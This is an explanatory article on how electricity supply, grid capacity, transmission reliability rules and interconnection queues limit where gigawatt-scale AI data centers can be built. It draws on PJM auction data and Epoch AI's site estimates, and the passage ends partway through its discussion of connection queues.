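# Electricity and grid constraints on where gigawatt-scale AI clusters can be sited

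## What a gigawatt of AI computing is and how it gets electricity

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that run day and night. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta develop and run their artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers packed with specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The largest can now each draw about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a large city. Few grids can supply that to a new customer quickly, because spare capacity is scarce and power plants, lines and transformers take years to build. Electricity supply has therefore become one of the main influences on where companies build the biggest AI sites. Some developers have put gas plants next to their data centers to avoid the wait, and others have looked to regions with plentiful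 energy, including Texas, the Gulf states and the Nordic countries.

### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1,000-watt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Fuel consumption depends on the total energy used, but lines and transformers have to be big enough for the highest power they will carry at any moment, so finding a place for a large data center is mostly a problem of power.

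A gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. That figure is rounded up a little. The average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), which works out to about 830,000 homes per gigawatt.

A gigawatt-scale cluster is an AI computing site, or a closely linked group of buildings, with an electrical capacity of about 1,000 MW or more. That capacity can be measured as IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, or as facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the site's own electrical equipment. Developers and utilities often quote facility power, and often for the finished campus rather than the part now operating, so reported figures for the same site can differ considerably.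 Many accounts describe OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as a 1.2 GW project, but it is 824 MW when measured by IT power.

The usual measure of the overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing hardware uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. A grid connection must supply enough power for the hottest afternoon, when cooling works hardest, so siting depends on the peak PUE, or facility capacity divided by IT capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, with very large cloud businesses) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence about a particular site. Google's data centers averaged an ordinary PUE of 1.09 in 2025, and the industry average for sites of 30 MW or more is about 1.44.

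The computer hall also has overhead, because each GPU needs processors, memory and network switches around it. Epoch AI allows for these by multiplying the chip's rated power by about 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts thus accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power and, at a peak PUE of 1.4, about 2,440 watts at the site boundary, so well under half of the electricity reaches the AI chips.

The largest site in the Epoch AI database is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI). Its estimated IT power is 1,246 MW. Multiplying by each of the two default ratios gives:

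| | Peak PUE of 1.2 | Peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1,495 MW | 1,744 MW |
| Energy in a year at full load | 13.1 TWh | 15.3 TWh |
| Energy in a year at 60–80% of full load | 7.9–10.5 TWh | 9.2–12.2 TWh |

The higher ratio is probably more accurate for Colossus 2, which is not a hyperscaler's site and relies on air cooling. The bottom row reflects that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The choice of ratio alone changes the answer by about 250 MW, more than the IT power of the world's largest AI site in August 2024.

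### From the power plant to the server

A generator in a large power plant typically produces electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer beside the plant raises the voltage to several hundred thousand volts for transmission. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so delivering the same power at ten times the voltage cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. Carrying one gigawatt at 345,000 volts, a common voltage for American transmission lines, takes about 1,700 amperes in each of the line's three phases, compared with about 17,000 at 34,500 volts.

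The high-voltage line ends at a substation, a fenced yard of transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that isolate a fault). Its transformers lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts for the cables that run to each building, and smaller transformers at the buildings lower it to a few hundred. Power supplies in the server racks convert alternating current to direct current, and the last converters, next to the chips, deliver it at around one volt. If the power goes out, batteries carry the load until backup generators, usually diesel, start. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that even a 100 MW data center needs large transformers and high-capacity switchgear, and sometimes a new substation on the transmission line. A gigawatt-scale cluster needs several times as much of this equipment.

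Several organizations share responsibility for this chain. In the United States, a utility usually owns the local lines and substations, signs the contract with the data center and sends the bill. In many regions a separate grid operator, such as PJM in the eastern states or ERCOT in Texas, runs the transmission system and balances supply and demand from second to second, though it owns few or none of the lines. State regulators approve utilities' rates and many of their investments. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, except on most of the Texas grid. The developer is responsible for the equipment on its own side of the meter.

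Memphis has a simpler arrangement. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, generates most of the electricity and runs the regional grid, and the city's utility delivers it. Colossus 1, the first data center that Musk's company built there, was drawing 150 MW from the grid in May 2025 and had asked for 150 more, according to a utility document cited by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. For Colossus 2, the company bought a former power plant site just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company generates power there with gas turbines and sends it to the data center over medium-voltage lines. Engineers call this on-site or behind-the-meter generation, because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

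The scale of the demand helps explain that choice. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with forecasts by Epoch AI, put the first Memphis cluster at about 150 MW, or 5 percent of the local utility's peak. That implies a citywide peak of roughly 3,000 MW. Colossus 2, at 1,500 to 1,750 MW of facility power, would increase that peak by at least half.

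### The largest sites and how fast they have grown

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, as the largest on 6 November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 was second with about 946 MW, and Abilene was third with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The database has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to the 1,246 MW used above, which puts it first, and left the other two unchanged.

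The largest sites by planned size are all in the United States:

| Site | State | Chip owner | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

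Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that only half of all proposed data centers above 100 MW will go ahead, and that only about a quarter of the total planned power will be actively used. The sites in the table are more likely to be completed than the average proposal, because the database includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

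Most owners do not publish their IT power, so estimates rely largely on what is visible from outside. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts at Epoch AI count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat each unit can remove, and convert the total to IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. The estimate can be badly wrong if they misidentify the type of cooling, as they once did at Fairwater Wisconsin, where they got 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much.

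Where the number and type of chips are public, multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs gives a more reliable estimate. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing disclosed three stages of expansion at Colossus 2, of about 210, 220 and at least 400 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes these figures to cover only the GPU servers. They add up to 830 MW, and adding Epoch's standard 14 percent for other IT equipment gives 946 MW. The cooling equipment visible in June suggested about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, so the three estimates agree fairly well.

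New Carlisle is harder to measure because Amazon's buildings there have no external cooling equipment to count. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the rise from 910 to 1,037 MW in October reflects two buildings that the analysts assumed were running, based on how long such buildings usually take to start up after roofing. Their latest image of the site was from June. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. Errors that wide make the order of the top three sites uncertain, but it is much safer to conclude that several sites have reached roughly a gigawatt.

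The record for IT power at a single site rose from 237 MW in August 2024, at a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, to 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the six records set in that period and found that the record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months (90 percent confidence interval: 8 to 13 months). The record for computing capacity doubled every seven months, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. It grew faster than the power record because newer chips do more work per watt.

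The trend rests on only six data points, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. The three record-breaking sites expected in 2028 would each have only about half the power that the curve predicts. A line fitted to the projected sites alone doubles about every 20 months. This might be the first sign of a slowdown, perhaps because a gigawatt is harder to find than 200 MW, but the analysts consider it weak evidence, and so far they are probably right.

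Construction can be quick. Crews at New Carlisle began clearing land in February 2024, and by June 2025 the site had 398 MW of IT power in operation. On that schedule, a utility that first learned of the customer when clearing began would have about 16 months to secure the electricity.

### Training, inference and the single large site

AI companies use their chips mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by running huge quantities of data through the chips and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until its outputs improve. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. A recent training run for a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, takes around 10^26 calculations, according to Ostrovsky. One chatbot reply takes about 10^14 calculations and roughly 0.6 watt-hours of electricity. Inference becomes a large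 load only because so many people, and increasingly so many automated agents, send requests.

A company can spread inference over many sites because each request needs only a small group of chips, which need not communicate with other groups. In training, which runs for months, every chip works on a share of each step and must combine its results with those of all the others before the next step can begin. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, and the easiest way to keep connections fast is to put all the chips in one place.

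Training runs have also outgrown the gains in efficiency. EPRI explains the growth in their power with a simple ratio:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

The computation used in a frontier training run had been growing by a factor of about 4 a year, the length of runs by 1.26, and the energy efficiency of the hardware by up to 1.4. Dividing the first figure by the other two gives 2.27, so the power needed for a run more than doubled each year. GPT-4 was trained on a cluster that drew about 22 MW in early 2023, and two years later Grok 3 used one of about 150 MW.

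The forecast that followed, in August 2025, assumed that computation would keep growing at 4.2 times a year and that the length of runs would grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, more slowly than before. Many runs already lasted about 100 days. Developers cannot stretch their runs indefinitely to save power, because a run longer than 14 or 15 months is likely to lose to one that starts later with better chips and methods. On these assumptions, the largest runs would need 1 to 2 GW each by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The sites planned for 2028 are big enough for that year's figure. The 2030 figure is much more speculative, because EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the electricity and thought the top of the range less likely to be achievable.

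The forecast depends mostly on how fast computation grows. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computation that comparable models had needed, and the training drew around 3 MW of power. Some observers concluded that giant clusters might be unnecessary, but American cloud companies went on to raise their spending. More efficient training can lead a company to train a better model rather than build a smaller cluster, and so far companies have mostly done that.

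A company may build a gigawatt site large enough for a record training run and then fill it with smaller jobs or users' requests, as Amazon may do at New Carlisle. Final training runs made up less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development at the three companies for which Ostrovsky reports figures (OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai). Much of the rest went to experiments and abandoned models. OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference. Less of the work therefore needs a gigawatt in one place than the size of the sites suggests, even if a single training run cannot be split among several sites.

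Although Google had already trained models across several metropolitan areas, companies were still planning huge single campuses in 2025. EPRI suggested that year that one practical reason was that they had not yet run out of sites with adequate grid connections. It expected that getting more than a few gigawatts at one site would be extremely difficult.

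## When a grid has room for another gigawatt

When a utility tells a developer that it has enough electricity for a new cluster, it could mean any of three things. It might have enough power plants to meet everyone's demand when supply is tightest. It might have enough room on the lines and transformers between those plants and the site. Or it might expect the grid to recover smoothly if something breaks after the cluster connects. A region can pass one of these tests and fail another. On the evening of 10 July 2024, Northern Virginia had enough generation and its transmission system survived a faulty line, but data centers drawing about 1,500 MW dropped off the grid in less than two minutes, leaving operators with a sudden surplus of power.

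### How much a power plant counts

Planners start from the highest demand they expect in a year and aim to have more capacity than that. The surplus, as a share of peak demand, is the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (installed capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A region with 120 GW of power plants and a peak demand of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 20 percent. The reserve covers breakdowns, extreme weather and demand forecasts that turn out too low. PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., sets its target margin so that it should run short of power on only one day in ten years, on average.

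Installed capacity counts a megawatt of solar panels the same as a megawatt of nuclear plant, although the panels produce nothing on a dark winter morning. Grid operators therefore also calculate accredited capacity, the part of a plant's rated output that they count on when supply is scarcest. PJM's current method, which federal regulators approved in January 2024, is called effective load carrying capability (ELCC). PJM's engineers simulate the grid hour by hour and add up the energy that customers would have to go without. They then add a little more of one type of plant and measure how far the total falls. If an extra megawatt of solar reduces the total by 7 percent as much as an extra megawatt from a plant that never fails, solar gets a rating of 7 percent.

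The ratings below come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* and the matching lists for the 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 auctions. Each list applies to a delivery year that runs from June to May.

| Type of resource | 2025/26 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 79% | 79% | 76% |
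| Gas turbine, gas only | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| 10-hour storage | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| 4-hour storage | 59% | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 34% | 37% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Customers paid to cut their use | 76% | 91% | 90% |

Solar's rating has halved because it measures the value of the next megawatt, and all the panels in a region produce at roughly the same hours. The first panels reduce the risk of outages on hot afternoons. Once there are enough panels to make those afternoons safe, the remaining risk is after sunset and on winter mornings, when another panel contributes almost nothing. That shift is nearly complete in PJM, which expected in a long-range study that winter would account for about 85 percent of outage risk in 2027 and close to 99 percent by 2031. PJM projects that the rating for sun-tracking solar will stay at 7 or 8 percent until 2042/43,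 so most of the decline has probably already happened.

Batteries lose value for a different reason. They flatten the peaks they discharge into, and the shortage that remains is lower but longer. A 1,000 MW battery that can run for four hours holds 4,000 megawatt-hours, enough to cover a 1,000 MW shortage for four hours. If the next shortage lasts eight hours, an identical battery can supply only 500 MW throughout, so it counts for half as much. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that extra four-hour batteries now add little on most American grids. The argument is sound, but PJM still credits them with 57 percent of their rated power, only two percentage points less than four years earlier. The effect may be stronger in places like Texas and California, which have built far more batteries.

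Even gas plants get less than full credit, because severe cold can freeze their equipment and interrupt their fuel at the same time. A turbine that can switch to a second fuel rates 17 points higher than one that burns only gas, which suggests fuel supply is a large part of the problem. PJM (2026) attributed most of the latest reductions to the growing share of risk that falls in winter.

### The headroom sum for PJM

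Headroom is the accredited capacity left after a region has covered its peak demand and required reserve. PJM's is easy to check because it buys capacity in a public auction, normally three years ahead. It forecast a peak of 164,579 MW for 2027/28 (Langbein, 2025, *27/28 BRA Results*). Adding a 20 percent reserve raises that to about 197,500 MW of installed capacity. PJM counted 77.2 percent of installed capacity on average, so it needed 152,400 MW of accredited capacity. This requirement is lower than the peak only because an accredited megawatt is a stricter unit than an ordinary one.

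The December 2025 auction secured 134,478 MW, and utilities that arrange their own supply outside it committed another 11,299 MW, for a total of 145,777 MW. That was 6,623 MW short of the requirement, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) puts the final gap at 6,517 MW, after allowing for 106.5 MW from customers who cut their use when prices are high. The auction produced a reserve margin of 14.4 percent, against a target of 20 percent. PJM had met its requirement in every previous auction since the market began in 2007.

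The next auction, in July 2026, produced nearly the same result:

| MW | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164,579 | 165,954 |
| Accredited capacity required | 152,400 | 156,013 |
| Secured in the auction | 134,478 | 138,318 |
| Committed outside the auction | 11,299 | 10,864 |
| Headroom | −6,517 | −6,831 |

Much of the growth shown in the table, about 3,500 MW each for supply and demand, is an accounting change. About a third of the increase in the requirement came from a higher peak forecast, and the rest came from a revised ratio between peak demand and accredited capacity. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) attributes the increase in supply mainly to better ratings for existing plants and to fewer plants staying out of the auction. New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW.

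At the 2028/29 ratio, a cluster that adds 1,000 MW to peak demand adds about 940 MW to the accredited capacity PJM needs. The new supply in that auction would cover little more than half of this amount. Supplying the full 940 MW would take about 980 MW of nuclear plant, 1,200 MW of combined-cycle gas, 1,600 MW of four-hour batteries or 9,400 MW of tracking solar. The solar figure is too low because solar's rating would drop further as developers built more.

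PJM had a comfortable surplus until recently. Its total reserve margin was 22.4 percent for 2019/20 and still 20.4 percent for 2024/25. About 54 GW of plants closed between 2011 and 2023, which did little harm while demand was flat and new gas plants replaced many of them. Data centers have since increased demand, and PJM notes that a gigawatt-scale load can appear in 12 to 18 months, much faster than anyone can build the power plants to supply it. More than 90 percent of data center demand is continuous, so nearly all of it is present when total demand peaks.

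A cap on the auction price explains only a small part of the gap. In July the price reached the cap of $325 per megawatt per day, compared with $28.92 for 2024/25, and about 1,280 MW of the capacity offered went unsold. Even if PJM had bought all the capacity offered, it would have been about 5,550 MW short. However, PJM warns that a low cap can discourage investment in later years.

Negative headroom means slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk (PJM, 2026), but it does not make blackouts certain. With the utilities outside the auction included, the region would enter 2028/29 with a reserve margin of 14.7 percent. Synapse, a consultancy hired by the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, modeled a range of futures for the region. In the worst of them, supply would fall short on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the level that PJM plans for (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability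 crisis if data center load growth continues*).

### How far the shortfall depends on forecasts

PJM has to buy capacity for data centers that do not exist yet, so its headroom depends heavily on which projects it expects to be built. Power Magazine reported that in January 2026 PJM cut its forecast for the 2028 summer peak by 4,414 MW, or 2.6 percent, partly because it had begun to apply stricter vetting to utilities' requests to add large loads. At the 2028/29 ratio of required capacity to forecast peak, that cut lowered the requirement by about 4,150 MW. Without the cut, the July shortfall would have been close to 11,000 MW.

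A further revision may remove most of the remaining 2028/29 gap. PJM plans to fill the gap with a one-time purchase of capacity and charge the cost to the areas where large loads are growing. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives 1 March 2027 as the start of the purchase, with a new calculation of the amount to buy. Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) reports that, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, down from about 6,800 MW.

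PJM's independent market monitor and state ratepayer advocates want it to go further and postpone its December auction until it has taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They argue that going ahead threatens reliability and could cost consumers billions unnecessarily. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, object to PJM's reserve calculation. They rebuilt PJM's model and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

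These criticisms cast doubt on the exact size of the shortfall, but they don't show that PJM has spare capacity. Removing a proposed data center from the forecast reduces the projected shortfall without giving the developer any electricity. The shortage may itself have lowered some of the forecasts, because projects that can't get power on time drop out or move to a later year. When PJM cut its forecast in January, the Jefferies analysts saw delays but no weakness in demand, Utility Dive reported. A few weeks later, PJM executives warned that the gap could reach 60 GW over the next decade without unprecedented action to build power plants, according to Bloomberg's *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom* (2026).

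### Lines that can lose one of their number

A region with spare power plants may still be unable to deliver their output to a particular site. Transmission planners follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to carry its load without exceeding equipment limits after any single element fails, such as a line, transformer or generator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, makes this rule compulsory for the main transmission system.

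Suppose a 1,000 MW cluster has two lines, each with a capacity of 600 MW. Together they can carry 1,200 MW, which looks like enough. But if lightning knocks out one of them, the full 1,000 MW shifts to the other almost instantly and overloads it by two thirds. The pair can therefore guarantee only 600 MW. Adding a third identical line doubles the guaranteed amount to 1,200 MW, because two lines would survive any single failure. For identical lines that share the load evenly:

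firm capacity = (number of lines − 1) × capacity of one line

Real lines rarely share load evenly, because electricity divides among paths according to their resistance and related properties, regardless of how much each line can safely carry. If the two surviving lines split the load 70 to 30, the busier one reaches its 600 MW limit when the cluster draws only 857 MW. Guaranteed capacity also falls back to 600 MW during maintenance on one of the three lines, because the grid must still be able to withstand the failure of one of the other two.

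The rest of the network has to pass the same test. Most lines near a site also carry power for other customers, and a new gigawatt changes the flows over a wide area. Planners simulate the failure of each important element, one at a time, and the first overload may appear on a transformer many miles away. So a developer with a substation at the edge of its land can still face years of work on equipment elsewhere.

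PJM applies a similar test to whole areas by calculating how much power each zone in its territory can safely import. For the 2028/29 auction, delays to transmission upgrades reduced the import limits for several zones, including Dominion's in Virginia, which contains the world's largest concentration of data centers. A new power plant in Ohio or Illinois would add to PJM's total supply, but it couldn't help Northern Virginia once imports reached the limit. Conversely, the site of a former power station may have strong transmission lines while the surrounding region has no spare generation.

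### What happens when a gigawatt disappears

Generation and demand have to match at every moment. All the large generators on a North American grid turn in step, at a speed corresponding to 60 cycles per second. If a power plant fails, the others slow down slightly and the frequency falls. If a large load disconnects, the generators speed up and the frequency rises, and voltages near the lost load usually rise as well. Operators have long kept reserves for the sudden loss of a big power plant, but because no customer was that big, they had less reason to prepare for losing one.

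A city's gigawatt of demand comes from hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses on many separate circuits, so a fault may black out one neighborhood but rarely disconnects the whole city. A gigawatt-scale cluster has one connection, or a few close together, and thousands of identical power supplies that react to a disturbance in the same way.

The 2024 event in Northern Virginia showed that separate data centers can behave like a single customer. NERC's review traced the event to a failed surge arrester on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, and each attempt caused another brief voltage dip, six in all within 82 seconds. Protective equipment cleared each fault in a small fraction of a second, as it should. But many data centers had backup systems that counted the dips and, after the third within a minute, moved the computers onto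 batteries and generators. These systems stayed disconnected from the grid until staff switched them back by hand.

The equipment worked correctly for its owners, since the computers kept running, but the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand at once. Nobody else lost power, and frequency rose only to 60.047 cycles per second because the eastern grid is so large. However, local voltages rose enough that operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports them.

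A smaller grid is less able to withstand such an event. In Texas, ERCOT found in 2026 that more than 3.2 GW of load was at risk of disconnecting in a disturbance. An earlier ERCOT study had estimated that its system could safely absorb a sudden loss of at most about 2.6 GW. A larger loss could raise the frequency enough that power plants shut down to protect themselves, quickly turning a surplus of power into a shortage. Even with ample power plants and strong lines, Texas might still have to limit how much voltage-sensitive load it connects.

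The remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges a site to stay connected during a short dip in voltage or return to its previous demand soon afterward. Large wind and solar farms already face such requirements because they also used to disconnect together. ERCOT proposed ride-through rules for large electronic loads in 2025. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set deadlines for national reliability standards for data centers (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'*). The commission's authority over reliability standards covers Texas, although its authority over wholesale markets does not.

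Many existing sites could probably comply by changing the settings on their backup systems, for example so that they tolerate more dips or reconnect automatically. Sites with more sensitive cooling or power equipment may need new hardware. Complying is likely to be much cheaper for a developer than a new line, and much easier to plan for at the design stage than to add later.

### Power swings during training

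Large training runs can disturb the grid even when nothing on the grid has failed. In each step of a run, the chips calculate at nearly full power and then draw much less while they exchange results. They also pause together when the system saves a copy of the model, or when one fault stops the whole job. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that, while they trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, these effects could instantly change the data center's power demand by tens of megawatts. A gigawatt-scale cluster could have many times that number of chips working in step.

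Demand from a large AI cluster can change much more suddenly than demand from homes. Independent variations among homes largely cancel out, so the typical variation in their total grows only with the square root of the number of homes. If 830,000 homes each vary by about 1 kW at random, their total typically varies by about 0.9 MW, or a tenth of a percent of a gigawatt. Homes do follow the weather and the time of day together, but those changes take minutes or hours and operators can predict them. If the chips in a 1,000 MW cluster all cut their power by 40 percent at once, demand falls by 400 MW, perhaps for less than a second, and then jumps back.

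Power plants cannot follow changes that fast. Repeated changes are worse, because turbine shafts have natural frequencies at which they vibrate, and so do groups of generators in different parts of a grid. Power swings that repeat near one of those frequencies can cause damaging oscillations to build up. Repeated swings of 100 MW might therefore be more dangerous than a single drop of several hundred megawatts.

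Developers can smooth the demand by running pointless calculations on idle chips, which keeps power steady but wastes electricity. Chip makers can limit how quickly their processors' power draw changes. Batteries or capacitors on the site can absorb the fastest changes before they reach the grid, but this requires more equipment. Inference is easier to handle because millions of separate requests average out, much as household demand does.

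### Whether American headroom runs out by 2027

Regions other than PJM are also under strain. NERC's 2025 long-term assessment found that 13 of 23 areas in North America could have too little generation at some point in the next decade, though some are at risk only in extreme conditions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that headroom across the United States is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. They tracked about 40,000 generating units and expect net new accredited capacity of only about 15 GW a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. They expect annual data center additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. They also expect solar and batteries to each add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year, but these additions count for less under effective load carrying capability (ELCC) ratings, which measure how much a source can be relied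 on when supply is tight. They expect less than 10 GW a year of new gas plants in 2026 and 2027.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University were much more optimistic in 2025. American grids have enough capacity for their highest peaks but use only about half of it on average. The researchers estimated that existing power plants could serve about 76 GW of new load if the new customers accepted cuts equal to 0.25 percent of their maximum annual use. They did not model transmission limits, so the estimate covers only the first of the three tests.

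The two findings are compatible because SemiAnalysis asks how much new load the grid can serve in every hour of the year, while the Duke team asks how much it can serve if that load cuts its use in the worst hours. PJM's ratings support the Duke team's basic point. PJM gives customers who agree to cut their use a rating of 90 percent, almost as high as a nuclear plant's. But the cuts would probably have to be long at times. Even a battery that can run for ten hours gets a rating of only 76 percent, which suggests that some of the dangerous periods last longer than that, as a winter cold spell can. A cluster that could pause only for two hours on a summer evening might not be able to help.

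The SemiAnalysis date also depends on its demand forecast, which is far above what many utilities now expect. If only half of the large proposed sites go ahead, as Uptime Institute predicts, headroom would shrink more slowly. The national total matters less to a developer than the figure for one region, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledge that skilled developers still find pockets of spare capacity that utilities have overlooked. However, there is fairly strong evidence that PJM has little or no room to supply another gigawatt of firm power before the end of the decade without new power plants.

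## What a place in the connection queue is worth

A developer who wants a gigawatt of firm power has to request a connection. By April 2026, large electricity users in Texas had requested connections for 445.8 GW of demand, more than five times the Texas grid's record peak of 85.5 GW. Companies that build power plants and batteries had asked to connect 453 GW. Press reports often confuse the two lists, and the similar totals make them easier to mix up.

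### Two queues on the same grid

An interconnection queue is the list of projects that have asked to connect to a grid and are waiting for study or approval. Power plants in a queue might eventually supply a new cluster, while large users in a queue compete with it for the same plants and lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has set standard procedures for connecting large power plants to the interstate grid since 2003, but local utilities and their state regulators have mostly handled connections for customers, even very large ones.

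S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables' Share Declines* (2026) reports that 1,740 GW of capacity was waiting in American generator queues in June, more than the capacity of all the power plants now operating in the country. But 83 percent of that capacity is renewable plants and batteries, which can be relied on for less than their rated output when supply is scarcest. In Texas, ERCOT (2026) listed 171 GW of batteries, 163 GW of solar and 48 GW of wind, compared with 65 GW of gas.

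Most projects in these queues never produce power. According to the 2025 edition of *Queued Up*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual report on the queues, only about 13 percent of the capacity that entered between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn most of the rest. The typical time from request to operation grew from under two years for plants completed in 2000–2007 to more than four years for those completed since 2018.

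Even a signed agreement doesn't guarantee that a power plant will be built. S&P Global found that over 22 percent of the waiting capacity now has an approved agreement, and it credits recent reforms for the rising share. In 2025, however, PJM said that projects totaling about 46 GW had completed its process but still weren't being built because of problems with permits, financing and equipment, which a faster queue would not have solved.

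The generator queue matters most to an AI developer when the region is short of power plants or the developer wants to pair its site with a new plant. Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026) found that plants in the parts of PJM and Texas where data centers are growing fastest had been waiting three to four years. Missing a deadline can add to the wait. The nuclear company Oklo said that a 750 MW project in Virginia would lose at least 18 months if it missed PJM's current round of studies, and FERC rejected its request to reinstate the project, according to Howland's *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project* (2026). PJM now has a fast track for plants of at least 250 MW that can be running within three years, but it will consider only ten requests a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*).

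### From application to energization

A data center developer applies to the local utility, stating the site's location, its maximum demand and when the developer wants each block of power. The utility usually charges a study fee and asks for proof that the developer controls the land. Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload after a single failure (the N−1 test), whether circuit breakers could still safely interrupt a short circuit, and whether voltage and frequency would settle after a disturbance.

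If the grid fails one of these tests, the engineers work out what new equipment would solve the problem and what it would cost. The developer normally pays for the substation and short lines that serve only its own site. Reinforcements farther away also benefit other customers, and regions disagree about who should pay for them.

Next, the developer signs an interconnection agreement and posts financial security, which the utility can draw on if the project fails. The utility can then commit to the major construction, which often takes longer than all the earlier steps combined. When the equipment is ready, the grid operator checks it and allows the site to start drawing power, a step called energization. A large site then increases its demand in stages, often over several years.

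Until a developer signs a connection agreement, a place in the queue entitles it to little more than a study. The place can still be valuable, because under a first-come, first-served system the earliest projects can claim the grid's existing spare capacity.

### Why one withdrawal upsets the next study

Suppose the lines into an area can safely carry another 1,000 MW, and three developers apply in turn for 600 MW each. The first fits within the spare capacity and pays for no upgrades. The second brings the total to 1,200 MW, so the utility charges it for a $300 million upgrade that adds another 1,000 MW. The third brings the total to 1,800 MW, which the upgraded lines can carry, so it pays nothing.

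If the first developer withdraws, the studies for the other two projects are wrong. The second project now fits on the existing lines, so it no longer needs the upgrade. The third does need it, and its bill goes from nothing to $300 million. If the third developer also withdraws because of the cost, nobody needs the upgrade. Engineers will have had to repeat two studies, and if the utility had already ordered a transformer, no project would need it.

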